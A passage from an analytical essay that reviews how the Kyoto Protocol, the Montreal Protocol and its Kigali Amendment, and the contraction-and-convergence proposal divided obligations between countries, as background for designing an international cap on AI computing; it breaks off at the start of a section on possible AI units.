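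Canada did ratify, but its emissions stayed far above its target. It gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the end of the first period. Canada was about 728 million units short. The government argued that staying would cost $14 billion, or roughly $19 a unit. Morel and Shishlov put the minimum cost at only $70 to $80 million, because by 2014 credits were selling for about 10 cents. The comparison is a little unfair, since the government could not have known in 2011 how far prices would fall, but it suggests that Canada could have complied cheaply if it had been willing to buy units from other countries.

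Canada's departure was legal. Any country could leave the Protocol with a year's notice, so a government facing a large shortfall could avoid the consequences by leaving in time.

These two departures reduced the treaty's coverage from the 38 countries with targets in 1997, which produced 39 percent of the world's emissions in 2010, to 36 countries, which produced 24 percent.

### Why the list did not grow

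A country could move to heavier obligations under the Protocol, but no level of income or emissions required it to. Under Article 1, a country counted as an Annex I party if governments amended the convention's list to include it or if it volunteered.

Few countries outside Annex I had a reason to volunteer for an emissions target. South Korea joined the OECD in 1996 but never accepted one. Neither did Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, whose emissions per person were among the highest in the world. China, which also had no target, overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, before the first commitment period began.

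Even a country that wanted a target could find it difficult to get one. Belarus was in Annex I but had no number in Annex B, and it asked for a target of 8 percent below its base year. Governments agreed to an amendment, but too few ratified it. According to the UNFCCC report, it had still not entered into force in late 2015, almost three years after the commitment period ended. Governments may have had good reason to hesitate, since Belarus was another post-Soviet economy and would probably have added more surplus allowances, or "hot air".

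According to Morel and Shishlov, global emissions rose by 37 percent between 1990 and 2010, while those of the 38 originally listed countries fell by about a tenth over nearly the same period. The listed countries produced 39 percent of global emissions in 2010, so emissions in the rest of the world must have roughly doubled.

### Did the listed countries comply?

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, at least on paper. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) compared the final emissions data with every country's holdings of units. Only nine of the 36 emitted more than their targets allowed, and all nine could make up the difference with units and credits. Their combined excess was about 1 percent of the emissions the treaty capped.

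Rules on forests and land use helped keep that number down. The secretariat's data show that 12 countries exceeded their assigned amounts if only emissions from energy, industry, farming and waste are counted. Italy, New Zealand and Slovenia came into compliance because they could also count the carbon their forests absorbed. New Zealand had emitted 20 percent more than its assigned amount.

Together, the countries beat their target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes to hot air and 0.4 billion to the land-use rules, and point out that the group would still have complied if either had been missing. Without the combined 2.6 billion tonnes, it would have fallen just short, but CDM credits, worth about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, could have closed the gap.

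Like the fall of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis made compliance easier for reasons unrelated to climate policy. Emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes a year between 2007 and 2009.

The second period was smaller because Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for it. AirClim (2024), a campaign group, rates overall performance as positive, mainly because the EU and the United Kingdom did much better than required. Norway and Switzerland needed outside units to comply. The amendment containing these targets entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period, so countries that met them before then were in effect acting voluntarily.

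### Did the treaty reduce emissions?

A country can meet an easy target without doing anything, so compliance alone doesn't show whether Kyoto reduced emissions. In 2019, the economist Nada Maamoun used data from countries without binding targets to estimate what emissions in the listed countries would have been without Kyoto. She found that actual emissions were about 7 percent lower. The estimate depends on how well countries without targets can stand in for those with them, which is debatable because the listed countries are industrialised and most of the others are not.

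Such a cut may still leave world emissions unchanged if production moves abroad. Carbon leakage occurs when a limit in one group of countries causes emissions to rise elsewhere. For example, a steel mill may close in a country with a cap, and its customers may buy from a mill in a country without one.

The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr looked for this in 2012, using data on 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. They compared each country's domestic emissions with its carbon footprint, which counts emissions from making its imports but not its exports. Because countries that ratify climate treaties may differ from others in ways that also affect emissions, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto commitments, assuming that joining the court does not itself affect emissions.

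They too found that commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent. But carbon footprints did not change, and the ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. If that is right, Kyoto mostly moved emissions between countries. In a later paper on trade between pairs of countries, they estimated that a commitment raised the carbon contained in imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 percent.

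Morel and Shishlov's data partly support the same conclusion. Consumption-based carbon dioxide emissions in the participating countries, excluding the economies in transition, rose by 5.9 percent between 1990 and 2011. But imports from countries such as China would have increased without a climate treaty. In the same participating countries, industrial output rose slightly between 1990 and 2010 while direct emissions from industry fell by a fifth, so their factories had not simply moved abroad. These countries may still have shifted to making cleaner products while other countries made the dirtier ones.

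There is fairly good evidence that the Protocol led to some reduction in emissions in countries with targets, but much weaker evidence that it lowered world emissions. Aichele and Felbermayr's data end just before the first period began, so they don't cover the years when the targets were in force.

### How the Paris Agreement replaced the split

Developed countries refused to repeat Kyoto's arrangement in the next treaty. Developing countries, especially the large emitters, did not want to lose the protection it gave them. The Paris Agreement avoided a decision. As Rajamani explains, it refers to developed and developing countries but has no annex listing them and does not mention the earlier annexes.

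Rajamani calls the Paris system of self-chosen contributions "self-differentiation". Under the agreement, developed countries should still lead with absolute, economy-wide cuts, while developing countries are encouraged to move towards such targets over time. The agreement sets separate rules for other subjects, such as finance and reporting, instead of applying a single division between countries everywhere.

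The Paris Agreement therefore solved the problem of coverage by giving up negotiated targets. China, South Korea and the Gulf states all have pledges, but no government has a fixed number of emissions units that it must stay within.

Even so, the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States remains a party until at least January 2027.

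### How much of the failure was due to differentiation?

Rajamani believes that matching lists of countries to lists of duties led to Kyoto's demise. But several of its best-known defects had other causes. Hot air arose from the choice of base year and from lenient targets for countries already on the list. A treaty with a target for every country could have had the same problem, and giving every country units for its 1990 emissions would also have rewarded any country whose economy had since collapsed. Canada's exit was a failure of enforcement, and Canada could have left a treaty with uniform targets just as easily.

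The American case is less clear. The Byrd-Hagel resolution makes it very likely that Kyoto had no chance in the Senate because it set no targets for developing countries. But the resolution's other condition concerned economic harm, and the United States later left the Paris Agreement, under which China does have a pledge. In his 2017 speech announcing the withdrawal, President Trump still complained that China could keep increasing its emissions. A different division of duties might have won over some senators in 1997, but there is little reason to think it would have kept the United States in the treaty for decades.

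Differentiation of Kyoto's kind, by contrast, does lead to low coverage. If Maamoun's estimate of a 7 percent cut is correct and no emissions leaked abroad, the cut amounted to less than 2 percent of world emissions, because the countries that stayed in produced only 24 percent of the total. That is little more than one year of growth at the average rate since 1990. Stricter targets would have helped, but most of the growth was in countries that had no targets. Differentiation of this kind also makes leakage possible, because production can escape a cap only by moving to a country without one.

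If every country had been given the same target, China and India would very probably have stayed out, and the Protocol would have covered no more emissions than it did. The problem was the form of their lighter treatment, which set no numerical target and had no end date.

The EU's internal division avoided both problems. Portugal and Greece could increase their emissions, but only up to a stated level and under a fixed EU total, and the group met its target. The EU had advantages that a global treaty lacks, including common courts and a long history of payments from richer members to poorer ones. Still, the EU's division is the best evidence in the Kyoto record that unequal targets can work when every member has one.

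## How did the ozone treaties give late developers extra time?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries ten more years than industrialised ones to restrict the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Developing countries still had a limit and a date when it would take effect, unlike countries without a Kyoto target, which had no limit on their emissions and no date for accepting one.

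### Who qualified, and what they had to do

Under the treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for extra time if its yearly consumption of CFCs and halons (a related group of fire-fighting chemicals) was below 0.3 kg per person when it joined or at some time before 1999. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone. Americans consumed well over 1 kg each in 1986.

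A country that qualified could delay its cuts by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". During the delay, its consumption could not go above 0.3 kg per person. Afterwards, it had to freeze its consumption and then cut it to zero.

| CFC rules | Industrialised countries | Article 5 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 consumption | Average for 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per person if lower |
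| Freeze at baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| Cuts from baseline | 75% in 1994 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007 |
| Phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

The ozone treaty gave developing countries ten years longer than industrialised countries to phase out CFCs, and the gap grew to 14 years as governments tightened the treaty several times. Under the 1990 timetable, industrialised countries would have stopped using CFCs in 2000 and developing countries in 2010. Industrialised countries later moved their own date forward to 1996, while developing countries kept 2010.

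Late developers could use the extra time without having CFC factories of their own. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2A* let producers in industrialised countries keep making CFCs for them after 1996, but the amounts had to fall by half in 2005 and to zero in 2010.

### How much consumption grew

The ceiling of 0.3 kg per person was generous. About 4.5 billion people lived in developing countries in the mid-1990s, so the ceiling would have let them consume about 1.35 million tonnes a year, more than the 1.1 million tonnes or so that the whole world consumed in 1986.

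Developing countries' consumption rose in the early 1990s, especially in China, but it never came near that level. China's average for 1995 to 1997 was about 58,000 tonnes, or less than 0.05 kg per person. Low incomes partly explain this, since few households could afford a refrigerator. The ceiling seems to have restrained almost no country, and the protection came mainly from the fixed end date and the measures that supported it.

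The baseline gave countries a reason to increase their consumption quickly, because a country that consumed more from 1995 to 1997 would receive a larger entitlement afterwards. Those years were still in the future when the Montreal Protocol was agreed in 1987, whereas Kyoto's base years had already passed. The incentive was probably modest for CFCs, because any factory that a government encouraged would have had to convert or close by 2010.

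### Who paid for the change

The treaty at first offered developing countries little money. In the 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, governments promised only to "facilitate" aid, credits and access to alternative technology. China and India joined only after governments agreed in London in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund.

Industrialised countries pay into the Fund, roughly in proportion to their shares of the UN budget. It covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs that the treaty imposes on a developing country. If a refrigerator factory must spend $1 million on new equipment and training to stop using CFCs, and the new process saves $200,000 in running costs, the incremental cost is $800,000. The Fund does not pay for additional capacity that the owner wanted anyway, or for the share of a factory that belongs to a company from an industrialised country.

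A 14-member committee, with seven members from each group of countries, approves the projects. According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors pledged $5.14 billion between 1991 and 2025. The committee approved $4.49 billion of spending in that time, and the Fund paid out $3.90 billion. The Fund has supported 144 countries, but about nine-tenths of the money it breaks down by type of country went to those with larger consumption.

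These are small sums for a change in several industries across most of the world. By the Fund's count, its projects have ended the yearly consumption and production of 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much each harms the ozone layer. That is about $9 of approved spending per kilogram, including some money that went to other chemicals.

Article 5 also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation". A country that cannot meet its limits because the promised help has not arrived may notify the secretariat, and the other parties must consider the matter before they start a non-compliance procedure.

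Donors' willingness to pay may be weakening. The treaty's expert panel, TEAP, estimated in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (May 2026) that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. In November governments agreed on $695 million, the Ozone Secretariat reported, and only $360 million of that is new money.

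### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* penalised countries for staying out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to stop importing non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and certain other goods containing CFCs. Under the treaty text printed in *Gesetzblatt der DDR* (1989), East Germany's law gazette, a non-member could be exempted from the import bans if the parties found that it fully complied with the treaty's controls.

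Without these rules, a country could have stayed outside the treaty and sold CFCs to members whose own factories had closed, which is the kind of leakage that weakened Kyoto. With the rules in place, a developing country that stayed out lost suppliers, customers and access to the Fund's money. Each country that joined shrank the market outside the treaty, which gave the remaining countries more reason to join. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that this effect was a large part of why the treaty succeeded.

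Every UN member state eventually joined. The restrictions now matter mainly for countries that have not accepted later amendments. The Implementation Committee (2026), which reviews compliance, detected no trade with non-parties in 2024 or 2025.

### The Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, when governments met in Kigali and added HFCs to the treaty.

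The ozone treaties used the same design, with four groups of countries. The UK government's *Kigali Amendment Montreal Protocol Substances Deplete Ozone Layer* (2024) contains the baseline for most industrialised countries, and the current Article 5 contains the baselines for developing countries.

| Group | Baseline: average HFC consumption, plus a share of the HCFC baseline | First limit | Final cut |
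|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–13, plus 15% | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | 2011–13, plus 25% | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22, plus 65% | Freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–26, plus 65% | Freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 |

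The HCFC share accounts for the HCFCs that countries still had to replace, often with HFCs. Developing countries had more left to replace, so they received a larger share.

The generous baselines make the early limits easy to meet for some of the largest producers. TEAP reports that China's HFC production is already significantly below its 2029 limit, and that India's is below both its 2028 freeze level and the limit after its 10 percent cut in 2032. The baselines resemble Kyoto's hot air in this respect, though the HFC limits keep falling for another two decades.

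By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. A ban on HFC trade with countries outside the amendment begins in 2033, which gives the other 22 parties a reason to ratify.

### Are countries complying?

Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Both began to fall in developing countries that year, before those countries' freeze took effect.

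The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, examined data from 122 countries and found 14 with HFC consumption above their baselines (EIA 2025). Several apparent breaches turned out to be data errors. Zambia, for instance, had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately. But Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, where tourism is increasing demand for cooling, exceeded its limit by 82 percent in 2024 before coming back within it the next year.

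In the latest data presented to the Implementation Committee, developing countries were at 35.9 percent of their HCFC baseline, and the limit for 2025 is 32.5 percent. The most serious case is North Korea, which exceeded its HCFC limits in 2021, 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the parties suspended HCFC trade with it, the first time they had used this penalty against a member. North Korea replied that it could not comply without the technical and financial help that UN sanctions had blocked. The suspension has had little practical effect so far, since no country had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021.

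### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

The largest known violation involved CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make insulating foam, and began after developing countries' extra time had run out. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the gas's concentration in the air was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that emissions since 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade, an increase of about a quarter, even though countries reported almost no production.

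The Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced part of the gas with measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which are often downwind of China. They estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Scientists could not locate the rest because too few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

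Chinese authorities inspected foam companies, seized CFC-11 and closed illegal plants, and the parties to the treaty pressed for better monitoring. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to about their pre-2013 level, and world emissions had dropped sharply. The timing suggests enforcement worked, although the atmospheric data cannot show which measure was responsible.

China's own reports had not revealed the problem. Outside scientists found it because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, where other countries can measure it. But the monitoring network still has gaps, and in November 2026 governments failed to agree on the arrangements for new stations. Observed levels of HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, also do not match what countries report.

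### Why the extra time could end

Under the ozone treaty, developing countries' limits tighten on dates known in advance, so the treaty did not need to decide when a country had become rich enough for heavier duties. Its list of developing countries is hardly more up to date than Kyoto's, and it still includes China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. This matters much less than it does under Kyoto, because staying on the list does not stop a country's limits from tightening. A company in a listed country choosing equipment in 1995 could see that CFCs had at most 15 years left.

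Governments could accept such dates because affordable substitutes existed or were close to market, so a developing country could phase out CFCs and still have refrigerators. Where substitutes were poor, as with some asthma inhalers, the treaty allowed exemptions. The HFC limits also rely on substitutes, though the Ozone Secretariat notes that some fire-suppression uses, such as in aircraft, still have no fully adequate one. It is much less clear whether AI has comparable substitutes.

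The small number of companies making the chemicals also helped. The American company DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the mid-1980s. Officials could control factories and imports without inspecting every refrigerator, and the big producers could expect to earn money from replacement chemicals.

Bargaining over CFCs was also easier because every country's limit would eventually reach zero, after which it would no longer matter who had started with the larger entitlement. HFC limits end at 15 or 20 percent of each country's own baseline, so countries that used more in the baseline years are permanently allowed to use more. An AI cap would probably leave a large amount of computing in use, and negotiators would have to decide how to divide it.

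## How does contraction and convergence divide a shrinking total?

Contraction and convergence is a proposal for dividing a shrinking total, such as the world's carbon dioxide emissions, among countries. Governments first choose a world total that falls over time (the contraction). Each country's share then moves from its present level to its share of world population by a fixed date (the convergence).

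### Where the idea came from

The proposal began with a dispute over how to measure each country's responsibility for the buildup of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The World Resources Institute, an American research group, had ranked India fifth. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi called the ranking "environmental colonialism".

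Agarwal and Narain objected to how the ranking treated natural sinks, mainly oceans, soils and forests. By the American group's figures, people emitted 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and the sinks absorbed 17,500 million. The ranking in effect gave each country a share of that absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the largest emitters received the most. Agarwal and Narain divided it by population instead. Their figures imply that India was entitled to about 2,800 million tonnes and emitted about 1,050 million, while the United States was entitled to about 830 million and emitted about 4,500 million. Countries that emitted less than their share could trade the unused part to countries that emitted too much.

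Their calculation had no transition period. Aubrey Meyer, who co-founded the Global Commons Institute in the United Kingdom in 1990, added one. He campaigned at the UN climate talks throughout the 1990s for a gradual move to equal shares.

The Africa Group, the African countries' negotiating bloc, took up the idea in August 1997, asking for a worldwide ceiling, emission rights per person and "a mutually agreed point of convergence". *Global Equity & Climate Change*, a late-1998 history by GLOBE International, a network of parliamentarians who supported the scheme, reports that the United States insisted at three in the morning on the last night of the Kyoto talks that December that everyone accept emissions trading. China and India answered that they could accept it only with "equitable allocations" per person. According to a transcript that Meyer reproduces in *The Economics of Climate Change*,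 Rungano Karimanzira then proposed for the Africa Group that the text mention a date for "Contraction and Convergence of global emissions". The Americans replied that this was not the moment for such a comprehensive change.

The UN did not adopt contraction and convergence, although some accounts claim it did. Article 17 of the Kyoto Protocol leaves later conferences to define the "principles, modalities, rules and guidelines" for emissions trading, and it mentions neither convergence nor equal shares per person. Even the Global Commons Institute's *The Kyoto Protocol and the Emergence of "Contraction and Convergence"* acknowledges that governments had deferred the core issue to the next year's conference.

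The scheme won support outside the negotiations. In 1998 the European Parliament called for convergence on equal rights per person by an agreed date, starting from the Kyoto targets. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body in Britain, endorsed the scheme in June 2000. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Per capita emissions of nations should converge by 2050, says UK commission* welcomed this as support "from unexpected quarters". The commission's *Royal Commission Calls for Transformation in the UK's Use of Energy* (2000) recommended that Britain plan to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent over 50 years, a figure consistent with a global agreement on contraction and convergence. The British government later accepted the 60 percent goal but did not commit to contraction and convergence.

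### The formula

The simplest version moves every country's share in a straight line:

share(t) = (1 − t/T) × present share + (t/T) × population share

Here t is the number of years since the start and T is the number until convergence. A country's entitlement in any year is its share multiplied by the world total for that year. A quarter of the way through, population has a weight of one quarter and present use three quarters. From year T onwards, shares depend only on population.

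The Global Commons Institute's own version works differently. As Wittmann and Wolfsteiner (2023), in *Distribution of a Global CO2 Budget*, set it out, the weight applies to last year's share and not to the original one:

share(t) = (1 − w) × last year's share + w × population share

The Institute considered two choices for the weight w. The first is t/T, which converges much faster than the similar-looking straight-line rule because each year's step applies to a gap that earlier steps have already narrowed. On a 40-year schedule with constant populations, it closes 78 percent of the gap in the first ten years and almost all of it by year 20. The second is w = exp(−a(1 − t/T)), where a higher a shifts convergence towards the end of the period. Meyer thought a = 4 gave "an even balance". On the same schedule, a = 4 closes about 29 percent of the gap in ten years and 72 percent in 20, compared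 with 25 and 50 percent for the straight line.

Two treaties with the same convergence date could therefore treat a poor country very differently in the years before it.

### A three-country example

Suppose the world emits 100 units of carbon dioxide a year and agrees to reduce this to 40 units in equal steps over 40 years. A rich country has 20 percent of the population and 60 percent of the emissions. A middle-income country has 30 percent of both. A poor country has half the population and 10 percent of the emissions. The table applies the straight-line formula, first with convergence after 40 years and then after 20.

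| Year | World total | Middle-income, either date | Rich, 40 years | Poor, 40 years | Rich, 20 years | Poor, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| 10 | 85 | 25.5 | 42.5 | 17 | 34 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 70 | 21 | 28 | 21 | 14 | 35 |
| 30 | 55 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 22 | 11 | 27.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 12 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 20 |

On the 40-year schedule, the poor country's entitlement more than doubles by its peak in about year 28, then falls. In the first ten years, the country's share doubles while the world total shrinks by only 15 percent. In the last ten years, its share grows by a quarter, but the total shrinks by more than a quarter. The formula therefore gives the poor country a catch-up allowance and a date when its entitlement stops growing, without any list of developing countries.

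The convergence date does not affect the climate in this example, because the world total is the same either way, but it makes a large difference to who emits. Over the 40 years, the world may emit 2,800 units. With convergence after 40 years, the rich country gets 1,200 of them and the poor country 760. With convergence after 20 years, the rich country gets 920 and the poor country 1,040. The earlier date moves a tenth of the world's budget from the rich country to the poor one, even though both schedules end at identical entitlements.

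The split also depends on which year's population figures the treaty uses. Suppose the poor country's share of world population grows from 50 to 60 percent by year 40, while the rich country's falls from 20 to 15 percent. If the treaty uses current figures, the poor country ends with 24 units and the rich country with 6. If it freezes the figures at year 0, they end with 20 and 8, and the rich country may emit 60 percent more per person than the poor one.

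*Convergence formula*, a guide to an interactive climate model, explains that without frozen population figures, countries would have no incentive to restrain population growth. That worry seems exaggerated, since few governments would try to raise the birth rate to gain emission permits decades later. But a base year also protects countries with stable populations from losing entitlements to fast-growing ones, which may be why the option appealed to treaty designers.

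### Two later variants

Michael Raupach and his colleagues simplified the division in 2014 by removing the timetable. They start from the total that the world may still emit and divide it once:

country's budget = (C × population share + (1 − C) × present share) × world budget

C is a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the formula is pure grandfathering, and at 1 it gives equal shares per person. In the example above, a weight of 0.5 gives the poor country 840 units and the rich country 1,120. Each country then decides how quickly to use its budget.

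The formula also shows more clearly how much grandfathering a convergence schedule contains. The 40-year schedule gives the poor country as much as a weight of about 0.43 would, and the 20-year schedule gives it as much as a weight of about 0.68 would. A government that would never accept "57 percent grandfathering" might well accept "equal shares in 40 years", though both divide the total over that period in the same way.

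Niklas Höhne, Michel den Elzen and Martin Weiss proposed "common but differentiated convergence" in 2006. Industrialised countries start converging at once. A developing country may emit whatever it would have emitted anyway until its emissions per person reach a set percentage of the world average, and then it starts converging too. The original paper contained no formulas, so Wittmann and Wolfsteiner supplied them, using 95 percent as an example threshold.

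In the three-country example, the poor country starts at 20 percent of the world average. If its emissions grow by 4 percent a year and its population share stays the same, it reaches the threshold of 95 percent of the average in year 27, partly because the average is falling. By then it emits almost 29 units, compared with the 22 it would get on the 40-year schedule, so the other two countries have to cut more.

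A very poor country whose emissions hardly grow does worse under this variant, because it receives no surplus permits to sell. Those who proposed it saw this as an advantage, since surplus permits look much like the "hot air" that Russia and Ukraine received at Kyoto. The variant also makes graduation automatic, which the Kyoto Protocol did not. Den Elzen, Berk and Lucas (2004), in *Simplified Multi-Stage and Per Capita Convergence*, had already compared ordinary convergence with a scheme in which countries take on heavier commitments in stages.

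### Are equal shares fair?

The egalitarian case starts from the fact that nobody made the atmosphere. Its capacity to absorb carbon dioxide is limited, and everyone needs some of it. The Global Commons Institute writes, "If the commons belongs to anybody, it belongs to everybody." On this view, equal division is the default, and anyone who wants a larger share has to justify it.

Many critics on the left think there are good reasons to depart from equal shares. The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou and two colleagues developed in the 2000s, gives poor countries more than equal shares would. It divides the cost of cutting emissions in proportion to responsibility and capacity. Responsibility is a country's emissions since 1990, and capacity is its national income, but both leave out people living on less than about $7,500 a year. The framework's standard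 case for 2010 assigned 32 percent of the world's cost to the United States and 0.8 percent to India.

Each country's target is its expected emissions minus its part of the cuts the world needs. A rich country's target can fall below zero, in which case it must eliminate its own emissions and also pay for cuts abroad. Equal shares can never fall below zero, because every country, whatever its record, gets a positive entitlement for each inhabitant.

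The philosopher Simon Caney objects to dividing emissions separately from everything else. In "Just Emissions" (2012) he argues that people have an interest only in what emissions make possible, such as heating, food and transport. Someone with cheap solar power can have all of these with few emissions, while a poor person without it may need more than an equal share. Agarwal and Narain had made a related point in distinguishing the "survival emissions" of subsistence farmers from the "luxury emissions" of the rich.

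Supporters of equal shares answer that a fairer formula is useless if nobody can agree on it. GLOBE International warned that with more complex indicators, 180 countries would bring 180 arguments about equity to every conference for the next hundred years. Supporters can also choose an earlier convergence date to partly make up for past emissions. But in the three-country example, even immediate equality gives the poor country no more than 1,400 units, and a single date treats a country that industrialised in 1850 the same as one that did so in 1990. Caney seems right about the principle, but equal shares are more practical because they require only a census.

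In a 2009 article, the American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein raise a different objection, that equal permits are a poor way to help poor people. The permits go to governments, which may keep the proceeds. Population is also a rough guide to need, because a large middle-income country gets far more than a small, very poor one. Rich countries that want to help the poor could instead give money directly to those who need it most.

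One reply is that equal shares were never meant as aid. If people in Chad have an equal claim to the atmosphere, then a rich country that uses their part is taking something from them, and it isn't for that country to decide whether they would spend the proceeds well. The other is that the comparison assumes generous cash transfers, which rich countries have not offered. If the actual alternative is to give permits to whoever emits most now, equal permits are much better for most poor countries. Neither reply answers the objection about governments keeping the money, which a treaty could only partly address.

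### Can anyone defend grandfathering?

Governments often use grandfathering, and Kyoto's targets were largely based on it, but few philosophers have defended it. Luc Bovens did so in 2011, drawing on John Locke's theory of property. For Locke, a person who clears and farms unowned land may keep it, provided that "enough and as good" remains for others. Bovens argues that early industrial countries started using the atmosphere when there was plenty of it, and built factories, houses and cities that depended on that use. In his view, they have to cut back once the resource becomes scarce, but their investments still give them some claim to a larger share than newcomers.

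The obvious reply is that Locke's condition no longer holds, because the early users haven't left enough and as good for others, so their claim to the excess has lapsed. Emitting is also hard to equate with farming, since it uses up a sink rather than improving the land. And after about 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report, nobody building a coal plant could claim ignorance of the harm.

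Part of Bovens's case still holds despite these replies. A town that grew up around a steelworks before anyone understood the harm can reasonably ask not to lose it overnight. But this justifies time to adjust, not a permanently larger share, and a convergence schedule provides that time. Contraction and convergence is itself grandfathering with an end date, and the concession is large. On the 40-year schedule in the example, the rich country has a fifth of the people and gets 43 percent of world emissions.

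### Why governments never adopted it

Contraction and convergence would have divided the burden unevenly. In 1990, according to the Global Commons Institute, the United States had about 4 percent of the world's population and 25 percent of its carbon dioxide emissions, while India had about 15 percent of the population and 3 percent of emissions. If world emissions had been cut by 60 percent and divided equally per person, with no change in population shares, India could have doubled its emissions while the United States would have had to cut its own by 94 percent. The United States could have bought permits instead, but the Senate would then have had to approve large and visible payments to India and China.

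GLOBE International reports that American officials privately called the scheme "the only game in town", and argues that the Senate's Byrd-Hagel resolution amounted to a demand for it. That argument is wishful, because many other schemes could have imposed the limits on developing countries that the senators wanted.

Developing countries were divided as well. Many distrusted any talk of limits on their own emissions, even generous limits. India continued to promote equal shares, and in 2007 its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that India's emissions per person would never exceed those of developed countries. India could accept this ceiling without a treaty, and the promise didn't commit anyone to convergence.

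China's interests changed as its emissions per person grew. In 1997 Song Jian, a senior Chinese official, reported that many people in China, particularly scientists, wanted an emissions standard per person. He estimated that China needed 30 to 40 years to catch up even with moderately developed countries. Its emissions per person passed the world average in the mid-2000s and the EU's in about 2013. By 2009 Chinese researchers were arguing for equal cumulative emissions per person, which would count past emissions and so leave China more room. A country whose emissions per person are rising quickly past the world average has little reason to sign a schedule that would soon require it to cut them.

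The idea still had prominent supporters at that time. *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from a 2008 review for Australia's governments, lists favourable discussions in Germany and the United Kingdom and growing international support. But the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to agree on binding targets. Contraction and convergence requires governments to agree on a world total before they divide it, and under the Paris Agreement there is no negotiated total because each country chooses its own contribution.

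### Models and court cases

Researchers still use the formula to estimate fair contributions. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research includes it in REMIND, its model of the world's economy and energy system. The code gives population a weight of (year − 2020)/30, so regional shares move in a straight line from their 2020 levels to equal shares per person in 2050.

Judges have also used such estimates, usually to check a government's plans rather than to set a binding quota. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the Netherlands' emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by 2020. The court relied on a range for industrialised countries that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2007, which was based on several methods, including contraction and convergence.

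Equal shares had a more direct role in Germany. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court considered a national budget of 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards, which the government's environmental advisers had calculated from Germany's share of world population. The judges acknowledged that the figure was uncertain but still found that the climate law would let Germany use up most of the budget by 2030, leaving too much of the burden for later. They ordered parliament to set targets for the years after 2030.

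The European Court of Human Rights cited a similar estimate against Switzerland in 2024. If the carbon budget were shared equally per person from 2020, Switzerland's planned emissions would use up its share by about 2034. The Court criticised Switzerland for having no national carbon budget but left the method of calculating one to the government.

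## What would equal AI entitlements be counted in?

Contraction and convergence needs a quantity that governments can measure, divide and take back. Carbon dioxide emissions meet all three conditions. For AI, negotiators would have to choose among several quantities, some of which cannot be divided.

### Five possible units

| Unit | Can negotiators divide it into shares? | Can a leader give it back? |
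|---|---|---|
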